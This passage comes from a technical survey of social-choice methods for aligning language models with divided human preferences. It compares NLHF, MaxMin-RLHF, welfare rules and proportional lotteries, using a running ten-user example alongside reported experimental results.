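Blue has more first-choice supporters than green, but the lottery picks it a third as often. This is because each option's probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two, and green beats red by only one vote. The lottery shows that the group disagrees but gives a misleading picture of how opinion is divided.

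If majority preferences don't form a cycle, the maximal lottery may not mix answers at all. In the ten-user example, A beats both other answers, so the lottery gives A every time, and it would do the same if the vote were 51 to 49. Munos and colleagues have argued that NLHF can produce more varied responses than reward-based training, but this depends on how users' preferences are arranged. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that preparing for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic a goal for training a language model.

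### How much average utility can a method lose?

The strongest argument for NLHF concerns average utility, which it never observes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give every user utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that users waver as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, with each utility gap multiplied by a number η, the inverse temperature. A larger η means less noise. They then calculate each method's distortion, given unlimited comparisons:

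distortion = worst case, over all populations, of (highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility delivered)

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. NLHF achieves exactly this. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most the square of D(η), and for large η it is at least about η, twice the best possible.

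| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion, achieved by NLHF | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limit for NLHF follows from a short argument. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Write U for average utility. Because the logistic curve is steepest at the centre, Gölz and colleagues can show that

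share preferring y to z − ½ ≤ η × [¼U(y) − kU(z)]

where k is the average slope of the curve between 0 and η. The same holds for policies. If the NLHF policy wins at least half the time, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4k) times as high. That ratio equals D(η).

An example with an intense minority proves that no method can do better. At η = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses the special response, and the large group chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, against less than 0.01 for any other, but no method can identify it from the comparison data.

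Two or more comparisons from each user could in principle reveal the minority. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response in pairwise votes. To do better, a method would sometimes have to favour a response that loses every pairwise vote, which few voting theorists would accept.

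NLHF's advantage over RLHF grows when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model. NLHF keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within the same distance, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two responses that matter, so RLHF picks the one that only a tiny minority likes over one that most users like a little. High distortion can therefore hurt a majority as well as a minority.

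All these guarantees rely on people choosing less consistently when they care less. In a large population divided like the ten users, NLHF always gives C at η = 4, where C narrowly beats A, and always gives A at η = 5, where A narrowly beats C. If users always follow their rankings, the guarantees disappear. For example, if the utilities of the six are divided by 100, A is worth only 0.01 to each of them and averages 0.006, while B still averages 0.40. Users who always follow their rankings would vote as before, and NLHF would still give A every time. With η = 5, the six would choose almost at random, and B would win about 69% of its comparisons with A.

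### What the four users get

With the original rankings, the Borda count, the Copeland-based rule and the maximal lottery all select A. A's average utility is 0.60, compared with 0.66 for C, so the loss is modest in this case. But the four users in the minority get an answer that is worth nothing to them, just as they do under standard training.

Like the Borda count, these rules pass the equal-weight test but do badly on acceptability when they choose A over C. They fail the share test because B never appears. Always giving A also hides the disagreement, so it fails on recoverability. Maximal lotteries do better on share when there is a cycle, but the nine-person example shows that a group's share can be far from its size. None of the rules gives users a protected say, because each returns the same result for everyone, even on personal matters.

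Lower distortion would not necessarily help the four, because A can itself have the highest average utility, as it does when the six value C at only 0.5. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, look for guarantees that hold for several groups at once, but they do so by letting a system serve different lotteries to different users.

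## Does protecting the worst-served group keep minorities in view?

The voting rules all choose A, which is worth nothing to the four users in the minority. A developer who can estimate utilities could instead judge each result by how it distributes utility among the users. The methods that do this differ in how much extra weight they give to badly served users.

### The sum, the product and the minimum

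Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, or equivalently their geometric mean. It takes its name from John Nash, who studied it as a solution to bargaining. *Balancing Act* (2024) treats the sum, Nash welfare and the minimum as three cases of one formula, the generalised mean:

M(p) = (average of u^p)^(1/p)

The power mean of users' utilities is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest utility as p falls toward minus infinity. Under Nash welfare, raising one user's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 1, because both utilities double. If any user's utility is zero, Nash welfare is zero.

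If the system must always give the same answer, all three rules select C for the ten users. C has the highest average (0.66), the highest geometric mean (also about 0.66) and the highest minimum (0.6), while A and B are each worth zero to at least one user. The rules give different results when the system can use a lottery, or when the six users in the majority value C at only 0.5.

| Value of C to the six | Rule | Best lottery | Each of the six gets | Each of the four gets |
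|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Sum | Always C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Nash | Always C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Minimum | C 10/11, B 1/11 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | Sum | Always A | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Nash | C 4/5, A 1/5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | Minimum | C 10/11, A 1/11 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the second case, only the sum, of the three rules, leaves the four poorly served. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) concludes that welfare-based methods reduce dominance by one party but depend strongly on which welfare function the developer picks.

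The maximin lottery does well on the acceptability test, since nobody could gain without making someone else the worst off. But it doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. It would be the same with a 9–1 split, so an observer could not recover the 6–4 split from it. Nash welfare takes these numbers into account. If A and B were the only options, it would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, while maximin would choose each half the time.

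Maximin also fails the equal-weight test in one sense. In the original example, a weighted sum justifies maximin's lottery only if each of the four users counts about 2.6 times as much as each of the six. A defender can reply that the rule treats users alike, because the extra weight would go to the six if they were worse served.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the goal of maximizing the worst-served group's utility into language-model training. It estimates a reward model for each group of users and treats that model's scores as the group's utilities.

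1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each user joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that user's comparisons.
3. The developer refits each reward model to its members' comparisons, then repeats the second and third steps until the groups settle.
4. During policy training, the developer keeps checking which group has the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise it.

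The last step aims at

max over π of min over groups u of [average r_u(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ starting policy)]

where r_u is the reward model of group u.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate this with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. A pooled fit targets the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They prove that it must therefore miss a distinctive group's own reward function:

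distance between pooled and group parameters ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and D is a limit on the size of the features. A second theorem extends this to the trained policy. The smaller and more distinctive the group is, the more it loses compared with having a policy trained for it alone.

The result is a fair criticism of pooling, but "impossibility" overstates it. Any policy that treats everyone the same, including the one MaxMin-RLHF trains, will fall short of what some group would choose for itself. The problem is how pooling weights the groups, not its use of a single score, since a reward model that ranked C first would lead the system to give C.

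The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews for simulated users, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the users. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4 to judge how often its answers beat the starting model's on 50 prompts. The table gives the results for the second group in each of three pairs of groups.

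| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, outnumbered 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the single reward model with equal groups is a closer comparison than the last column, against which the gain looks large. In that closer comparison, it gained between 2 and 8 points, which is not much on 50 prompts. The other group in each pair also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF than under either alternative, which suggests that the groups' wishes were largely compatible. For example, a review can be both positive and short. For the ten users, by contrast, moving from C toward either group's favourite hurts the other group.

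### What happens when the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as the standard approach to fairness between groups, but finds that it works worst for the people who most need it. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and training then relies on a poor estimate of what the group wants. In the paper's rerun of the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority.

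Their remedy assumes that groups share some tastes. The reward model has a shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, and a small set of weights for each group. In a version of the film-review task where everyone liked brevity and the minority also wanted positive reviews, a minority with 1% of the data scored 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 with the shared layer. Training on the users' true preferences gave 0.81.

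On school mathematics problems, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The shared layer raised the minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29 when the minority had 5% of the data. At 15% and 20%, however, plain MaxMin-RLHF did better (0.32 against 0.28, and 0.30 against 0.27). This is probably because borrowing from the majority's data helps a group with almost no data but distorts the estimate of its preferences once it has enough of its own. All the users were simulated, and the method was given each user's group.

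Another response is to collect more feedback where it would help most. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns a reward function for each party, then trains one policy to maximise the sum, Nash welfare or minimum of the parties' rewards. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare objective earlier, when the developer decides whose feedback to buy.

Training difficulty is a further obstacle. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable, because it balances competing objectives, and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning. Group robust preference optimisation avoids the separate reward models. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains that it gives more weight during training to groups whose preferences the model currently fits badly, with an adjustment so that small groups are not disadvantaged.

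A model can fit a group badly without serving it badly, though. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss cannot fall below about 0.69 per judgment. Training could keep adding weight to that group without helping anyone in it. *TPO* (2026) criticizes these methods for assuming that each group's prompts and preferences will stay as they were in the training data, and proposes a method that allows for changes in both.

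### Turning limits on harm into training constraints

Maximin puts the worst-served group ahead of everything else. A developer might prefer to maximise total utility while guaranteeing that nobody's utility falls below some level. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out how to do this when each user's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

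Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney. Write α for the difference in features between the options, P for the system's chance of picking the first, and θ for one user's list of weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues define the system's impact as

impact = average over all choices of [α × (P − ½)]

The impact is a list with one number for each feature. In the kidney case, one number records how much longer the chosen patients had waited, on average, than patients picked at random. A user's gain over random choice is then

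gain = θ · impact

which means multiplying each number in the impact by the user's weight for that feature and adding up the results.

This makes the problem much simpler because utility depends linearly on the impact, while its dependence on the model's parameters is complicated. The achievable impacts also form a convex set, so a mixture of any two is achievable as well. The paper proves that for any impact inside this set, a developer can find model parameters that produce it. Developers can therefore use the "impact space" to decide what the system should do for people before working out how to train it.

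The developer can limit harm to a user with a linear constraint, θ · impact ≥ b, where θ is the user's weights and b is the lowest gain the developer will accept for that user. For a group, θ is the group's average weights. Setting b to zero guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice. Setting it to the highest level that everyone can reach at once gives the maximin rule.

The best constrained solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight for users who would otherwise fall below their floor. Suppose the six of the ten users value C at 0.5, and everyone must get a utility of at least 0.3. The best lottery gives A and C half the time each, which is worth 0.75 to each of the six and 0.3 to each of the four. This lottery maximizes a weighted sum in which each of the four counts 1.25 times as much as each of the six. It raises the four from zero while slightly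 lowering the average, from 0.60 to 0.57.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems (in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups) and language-model responses. For the language-model responses, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters. Maximising the sum and standard RLHF both left some of these people worse off than random choice would. Floors removed that harm but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more.

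People choosing between kidney patients or between food recipients mostly agreed on which features were good but differed over how much each mattered. In the trolley problems and the language-model data, people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. The researchers also tested a system that answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. Its total utility fell short of the best achievable by 16% for kidneys, 26% for language-model responses, 31% for food and 42% for trolley problems, but it spread utility most evenly.

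These guarantees depend on the features, which may omit something that matters to a minority. As a partial check, the researchers added squared features to the users' utilities. Decisions based on the model without them then lost at most 4% of total utility.

### Can anyone tell who is worst off?

Finding the worst-served user requires comparing utilities between people, but pairwise comparisons don't determine each person's zero point. In MaxMin-RLHF, adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look well served, and training would shift its focus to another group. The gaps between scores are no more reliable, because a group whose members disagree gets small gaps even if each member feels strongly.

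Maximin can even give people a worse result when they have more at stake. Suppose the question matters three times as much to each of the four, so that B is worth 3 to them, C is worth 1.8 and A is still worth 0. The original maximin lottery never chose A, but the new one chooses it 52% of the time, because the four now look better off. The developer could equally record their higher stakes as a bigger loss from A, with B worth 1, C worth −0.2 and A worth −2. The gaps between the options are the same, but the lottery now chooses B 47% of the time and never chooses A.

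Nash welfare avoids half of this problem. Multiplying one user's utilities by three multiplies every product by three, so the choice does not change. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists this property as scale invariance. Nash welfare still needs a zero point for each user. In bargaining theory, the zero point is what each person gets if talks fail. A developer would have to choose an equivalent, such as the starting model's response.

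Another reply is to compare people only with themselves. In one test, Wojtowicz and colleagues limited each person's loss to 5% of the most that person could have gained from any system. This limit doesn't require a common scale for comparing people, but the sum they maximise within that limit does require one. Anyone who rejects maximin because utilities are hard to compare has the same reason to reject the sum.

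### Can one user dictate the result?

Suppose an eleventh user joins the ten and values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The maximin lottery, which had given C ten times out of eleven, now drops C and splits evenly between A and B. Every original user falls from 0.64 to 0.5 so that the newcomer can also get 0.5. Maximizing the sum always gives C, which leaves the newcomer with 0. Maximizing Nash welfare again falls in between, giving C about 80% of the time and B about 20%.

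Something similar happened in the language-model data. A few people whose floors were binding accounted for most of the loss to everyone else, and removing any one of them would have benefited the rest. Someone who agrees with Scanlon that complaints shouldn't be added up across people may accept this.

That defence assumes the developer has identified real complaints. Wojtowicz and colleagues used their estimates of people's preferences to predict new choices by the same people. They correctly predicted 88% of the kidney decisions and 75% of the choices between language-model responses, but only 60% of the trolley decisions, where guessing would get 50%. The lowest of thousands of uncertain estimates is likely to be low partly by mistake, so a rule that focuses on it may be responding to an error rather than a real complaint.

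The same framework offers two ways to limit the influence of extreme users. One caps how much the system may reduce everyone else's average utility to accommodate a single person. The other assumes some public spirit, so people must accept a personal loss if society gains enough. Both require the developer to choose a number. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them. They add that recruiting raters for standard RLHF already involves such a choice, and they leave open who should decide.

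### Who draws the groups?

Protecting groups instead of individuals makes the estimates steadier, but the result depends on the grouping. Suppose the developer sorts the ten users into two age groups, each with three members of the majority and two of the minority. Both groups have the same average utilities as the whole population. In the case where the six majority users value C at 0.5, protecting the worse-served age group means always giving A. The four minority users get nothing, although the developer can report that both age groups are equally well served.

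MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by grouping people according to their feedback. In the simulated tests, it sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but there were two types of user and the developer had told the method to look for two. If a population has three views and the developer asks for two groups, the method must put people with the least common view in a group with others who can outvote them.

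People also belong to several groups at once. Treating every combination as its own group could turn ten overlapping groups into as many as 1,024, many with hardly any members. Brodkey and Tamez instead learn one policy that can vary with users' group memberships and gives a guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They compare how well the policy serves each group with the best lottery for that group, not with how well it serves other groups, so nobody has to decide which group is worst off. The amount of feedback needed grows slowly with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF.

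The guarantee is strongest when a group's members agree, and distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite response. The bound weakens when they disagree, and the benchmark is only an average over the group. If the ten users were one group on the list and the six valued C at 0.5, the best single lottery for the group would always give A. The policy could then meet its target while giving the four nothing, unless the developer had also listed those four as a group.

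## Can a model give each view a share in proportion to its numbers?

Nearly all the rules so far look for one best result, judged either by votes or by utilities. Some researchers want a system's answers to vary as people's opinions do. If 60% of users think one answer is best and 40% prefer another, the system would give the more popular one about 60% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this goal distributional pluralism and write it as

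P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_people(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y an answer, and g the population that the developer has chosen to match. If nearly everyone in the population agrees on an answer, the model should nearly always give it, so the goal does not require variety for its own sake. The goal comes closest to the share test of standing. It also helps with recoverability, because anyone who asks the same question often enough can estimate how opinion is divided.

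### Scores that record disagreement

An early step toward this goal was distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023. Their reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss for a comparison in which someone prefers y to z is

−log Φ( [μ(y) − μ(z)] / √[σ(y)² + σ(z)²] )

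where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns a probability for each score on a fixed list, so it can describe a response that some people love and others hate.

For the ten users, a list of three scores is enough. Suppose A has a high score with probability 0.6 and a low one otherwise, B has a high score with probability 0.4 and a low one otherwise, and C always has the middle score. If scores are drawn independently and ties count as half, the model predicts that 60% of users prefer A to B, A to C, and C to B. All three predictions are exact, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit missed each by about three percentage points. The developer could also see from the ranges that A and B are divisive and C is not.

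Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the Anthropic data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the responses explain. For the normal version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed different standards, although the model had not been given that information.

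A developer can also rank responses cautiously, using the low end of each one's range. With this ranking, the version of the reward model based on a list of scores put the harmful response first in 13% of jailbreaks, down from 32%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. For the ten users, the cautious ranking would put C first.

That looks like the right answer, but the comparisons alone do not justify it. Ten other users could have produced exactly the same votes:

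| Ranking | Original users | Alternative users |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 |

In both populations, six users prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and six prefer C to B. But none of the alternative users ranks A last, and four of them rank C, the apparent compromise, last. The learned ranges show that people disagree about some responses, but not who disagrees or whether the people who dislike one answer are the same people who like another.

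### Several reward models in place of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a set of reward models, each of which has a consistent ranking of its own. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that prefer one response equals the share of users who do. When the match is inexact, they measure

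calibration error = average of [share of reward models preferring y − share of users preferring y]²

The average covers prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. Reward models can have different weights, which count toward the shares. The developer then trains one policy on each reward model. The system could show a user answers from several policies, let the user pick a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights, which is the only one of these options meant to produce proportional shares.

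Two reward models are enough for the ten users. One ranks the answers A, C, B and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. In general, finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in a practical amount of time unless P = NP. Halpern and colleagues prove this even for a single prompt where the developer knows every vote share exactly. The difficulty is in finding the set, because a fairly small one always exists. Ten responses never require more than 46 reward models.

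An approximate match needs fewer reward models. One can pick k users at random and give each a reward model that copies their preferences. If a share p of all users prefers some response, the average squared difference between p and the share in the sample is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k users must do at least as well as the average set, so about 1/(4ε) reward models are enough for a calibration error of ε, however many users there are. For an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points, 25 are enough.

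The argument shows that a small set exists but not how to find it, since developers never see anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the share of raters who preferred each response, instead of on the majority's verdict.
2. Calculate how far the current set is from the raters' shares on each pair.
3. Train another reward model to predict those errors, add it to the set, and readjust all the weights.
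4. Repeat until a further reward model no longer helps.

The method does not use raters' identities, but it needs several judgments of each pair. Much feedback data, including most of the InstructGPT comparisons, has only one judgment per pair.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain people's judgments of chatbot responses, the third contains people's judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and the fourth uses ten existing reward models as the raters. For each dataset, they trained up to eight reward models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model. On new prompts, sets of only two to four models often had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve if it gave a definite preference for every pair. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

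That is a low standard. On a pair that divides users 60–40, a definite verdict has an error of at least 0.16. But a Bradley-Terry model predicts percentages, and its error for the ten users is about 0.001. The comparison makes more sense if policy training turns every small score gap into a near-certain choice, which happens when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. Halpern and colleagues define calibration with that case in mind.

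Their examples also suggest that the reward models differ less than people do. The first five reward models in one set each selected a top-scoring answer from 100 candidate answers to the question of whether the Bible is based on facts. All five selected answers were cautious and neutral. One emphasised spiritual guidance and another historical evidence, but none read like the answer of a committed believer or a firm atheist. Halpern and colleagues welcome the absence of contradictory extremes, but a user with strong convictions might conclude that their view is still missing. The candidates all came from one starting model, so the reward models could only select views that the starting model had written.

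Calibration on pairs also doesn't determine how often each answer appears. The alternative users in the table correspond to another perfectly calibrated set, whose three reward models have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Drawing from this set gives A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each, whereas drawing from the set based on the original users gives A 60% of the time and never gives C. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot establish how many people would rank a response first in a longer list. That would require asking people for more than pairwise choices, such as full rankings or the best of several responses.

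Recording who made each judgment could also help, if each person makes enough of them. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tested sets of models on subjective labelling tasks. Pairing each model with one annotator worked well when every annotator had labelled many items, but less well on a dataset with 670 annotators, many of whom had labelled few.

### Which views count as outliers?

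A set of reward models that mirrors a population will include its most unusual members. To limit this, Halpern and colleagues give each reward model a disagreement score, the chance that it and a randomly chosen user differ over a randomly chosen pair. A reward model is an outlier if its score exceeds c times the lowest achievable score plus an allowance that grows with the calibration error. They prove that, for any c of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight. Removing them all adds at most 1/(c − 1) to the typical calibration miss.

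The purpose is to exclude views that most people would strongly reject. But the disagreement score measures only how often a view differs from other people's, not whether it is harmful or how strongly anyone objects to it, so a small religious community and a group of trolls could have the same score.

The pruning procedure can also remove reward models that are not outliers. Among the ten users, the majority's ranking disagrees with a random user 40% of the time, and the minority's does so 60% of the time. With c = 3, the minority's reward model is far from the threshold. But the procedure in the proof removes the reward models furthest from the set as a whole, up to 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, rather than testing each one separately. Here that limit is one half. The minority's reward model is the furthest away and has a weight of 0.4, so the procedure removes it, and the system answers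 exactly as the six majority users would. To exclude dangerous views, a developer would do better to examine what each reward model favours than how unusual it is.

### Drawing one user at random

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which picks one user at random and gives everybody that user's favourite answer. Despite the name, each user has the same chance of deciding. For the ten users, it produces A 60% of the time and B 40%.

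A developer might not have to draw a user for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when utilities are weighted sums of known features, one model with fixed parameters can match random dictatorship's average impact on people, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. But random dictatorship gives the ten users an average utility of 0.52, about 21% below the 0.66 from always giving C.

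Random dictatorship does much worse in the worst case. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that when people almost always choose what they prefer, the distortion of random dictatorship can be nearly as large as the number of options. Suppose each of 100 users has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one further answer at 0.99. Random dictatorship never gives the shared answer. Each user gets their own favourite 1% of the time, for an average utility of 0.01, whereas the shared answer would give everyone 0.99.

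The rule also requires a developer to know everyone's first choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pairwise vote shares do not contain this information. For example, A is the first choice of six people in one of the two populations of ten users and of two people in the other.

Kim and colleagues respond by calculating the largest share that each answer could have. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the number of such people cannot exceed the answer's support in its least successful comparison:

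u(y) = min over rivals z of [share of users who prefer y to z]

For the ten users, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. None of these limits could be lower, because each answer reaches its limit in at least one of the two populations. They add up to 1.4, so Kim and colleagues scale them down to get probabilities:

probability of y = u(y) / Σ u(z)

A then appears 43% of the time, and B and C 29% each. Whatever the true population is, every answer gets at least 1/Σu(z) times the share of users who rank it first. Here that factor is 71%, so B, which should have 40%, gets 29%. Kim and colleagues call this kind of guarantee population-proportional alignment. It depends only on first choices, so it does not guarantee C any share, even though C is everyone's second choice.

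With two answers the limits always add up to 1, and the shares are exact. With more answers the guarantee can become weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based only on pairwise vote shares can always give each view more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of answers. Suppose every comparison splits evenly. The developer then has no reason to favour any answer, so the safest course is to give each one equally often. But half of the users might rank one answer first while the other half rank it last. With 20 answers, the model would give that answer 5% of the time, a tenth of the 50% share due to the users who rank it first.

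Near-copies cause problems here, as they do for the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds a reworded version of B. If all ten users prefer the original wording, the copy has a u of zero and never appears. If they split evenly over the wording, both versions have a u of 0.4. Their combined share of the lottery is then 44%, up from 29% for B alone, and A's share falls to 33%. Under random dictatorship, the two versions would divide B's 40% between them.

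### Proportional shares against majority rule

A proportional rule cannot also follow the majority. If six of ten users prefer A and four prefer B, a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner must give A every time. Any guarantee that B gets some fraction of its share requires giving B sometimes. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point between these aims with a setting s:

probability of y ∝ u(y) × exp(s × u(y))

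At s = 0 this is the original method. As s grows, the share of the answer with the highest u approaches 100%, and a Condorcet winner always has the highest u. For the ten users, setting s to 10 gives A a share of 85% and B and C just under 8% each.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each run. They measured how often the recommended film beat one picked at random. They also calculated what fraction of its proportional share each film received, and took the lowest fraction as the second measure.

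| Method | Comparisons won against a random film | Worst-treated film's fraction of its due |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| New method, s = 0 | 59.9% | 0.487 |
| New method, very large s | 77.8% | 0 |

At s = 0, every film appeared at least about half as often as its supporters' numbers would justify. The theoretical guarantee was only 26%, because the limits averaged 0.19 per film and added up to about 3.8. The win rate is lower partly by definition, since pairwise comparisons favor majority views and any system that sometimes represents a minority view will lose more of them.

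The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about favourite colours for 1,000 simulated people. The colour furthest below its proportional share received 9% of that share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. In another test, GPT-4.1 simulated two groups with 80% and 20% of the population. Exact proportions should be possible with two groups, but the group further below its proportional share received only 14% of it when the groups differed in expertise and 50% when they differed in preferred style. The figures for DPO were 13% and 38%. Kim and colleagues think that GPT-4.1's errors in classifying the responses obscured the effect of s. They also prove a limit on how much a group can increase its share by misreporting.

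Changing policy training while keeping the ordinary reward model can also avoid one-sided output. Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, proposed a version of RLHF that makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. If one response wins 51% of comparisons against another, it would then appear 51 times for every 49 times the other does. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that methods built on a game between two policies, such as NLHF, cannot reproduce preferences in proportion like this.

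But this approach matches the Bradley-Terry fit, not the number of people behind each view. With the scores fitted to the ten users, A would appear 43% of the time, C 33% and B 25%. C would appear more often than B, even though four people like B best and C is nobody's favourite.

### Proportions across many decisions

A system can also treat people proportionally without a lottery, by following different groups' preferences in different cases. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study systems that rank items by a fixed weighted sum of their features. Each type of voter has its own preferred weights. A type that makes up 40% of the population should agree with the system's order on at least 40% of pairs in the long run.

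Developers usually combine people's weights by averaging them. Suppose a population is split 60–40, and the minority's weights are the exact opposite of the majority's. The average is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights. A system that uses this average ranks all items in the same order as the majority, so the minority disagrees with it on every pair.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises

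Σ (share of type i) × (angle between the system's weights and type i's weights)²

If items are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights that are θ degrees apart agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of pairs. In the example, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's weights and 108 degrees from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. The paper proves that, for evenly spread items, the angular mean gives every type at least its share in almost any population. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this within each batch of items, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

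The way the system reaches those percentages makes the result less attractive. When two groups want exactly opposite things, weights at 72 degrees to the majority's must depend mostly on features that neither group cares about, so the system in effect settles most of the dispute by something irrelevant, much as a coin toss would. The entitlement is also low for small groups. A random order agrees with everyone on half of all pairs, so a group with 10% of the population is entitled to less agreement than chance would provide.

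On three datasets of real preferences, participants' weights were so similar that even the plain average gave everyone their share. The angular mean did clearly better only after Baharav and colleagues selected participants who disagreed more. A voting rule that can adjust to each batch did even better.

### Is a proportional share what users would want?

Proportionality is about how often a view appears, but users may care more about what they get. The table shows how the different lotteries affect the ten users, given their original utilities.

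| Method | A | B | C | Each of the six gets | Each of the four gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Kim and colleagues, s = 0 | 43% | 29% | 29% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Probabilities proportional to exp(r) | 43% | 25% | 33% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

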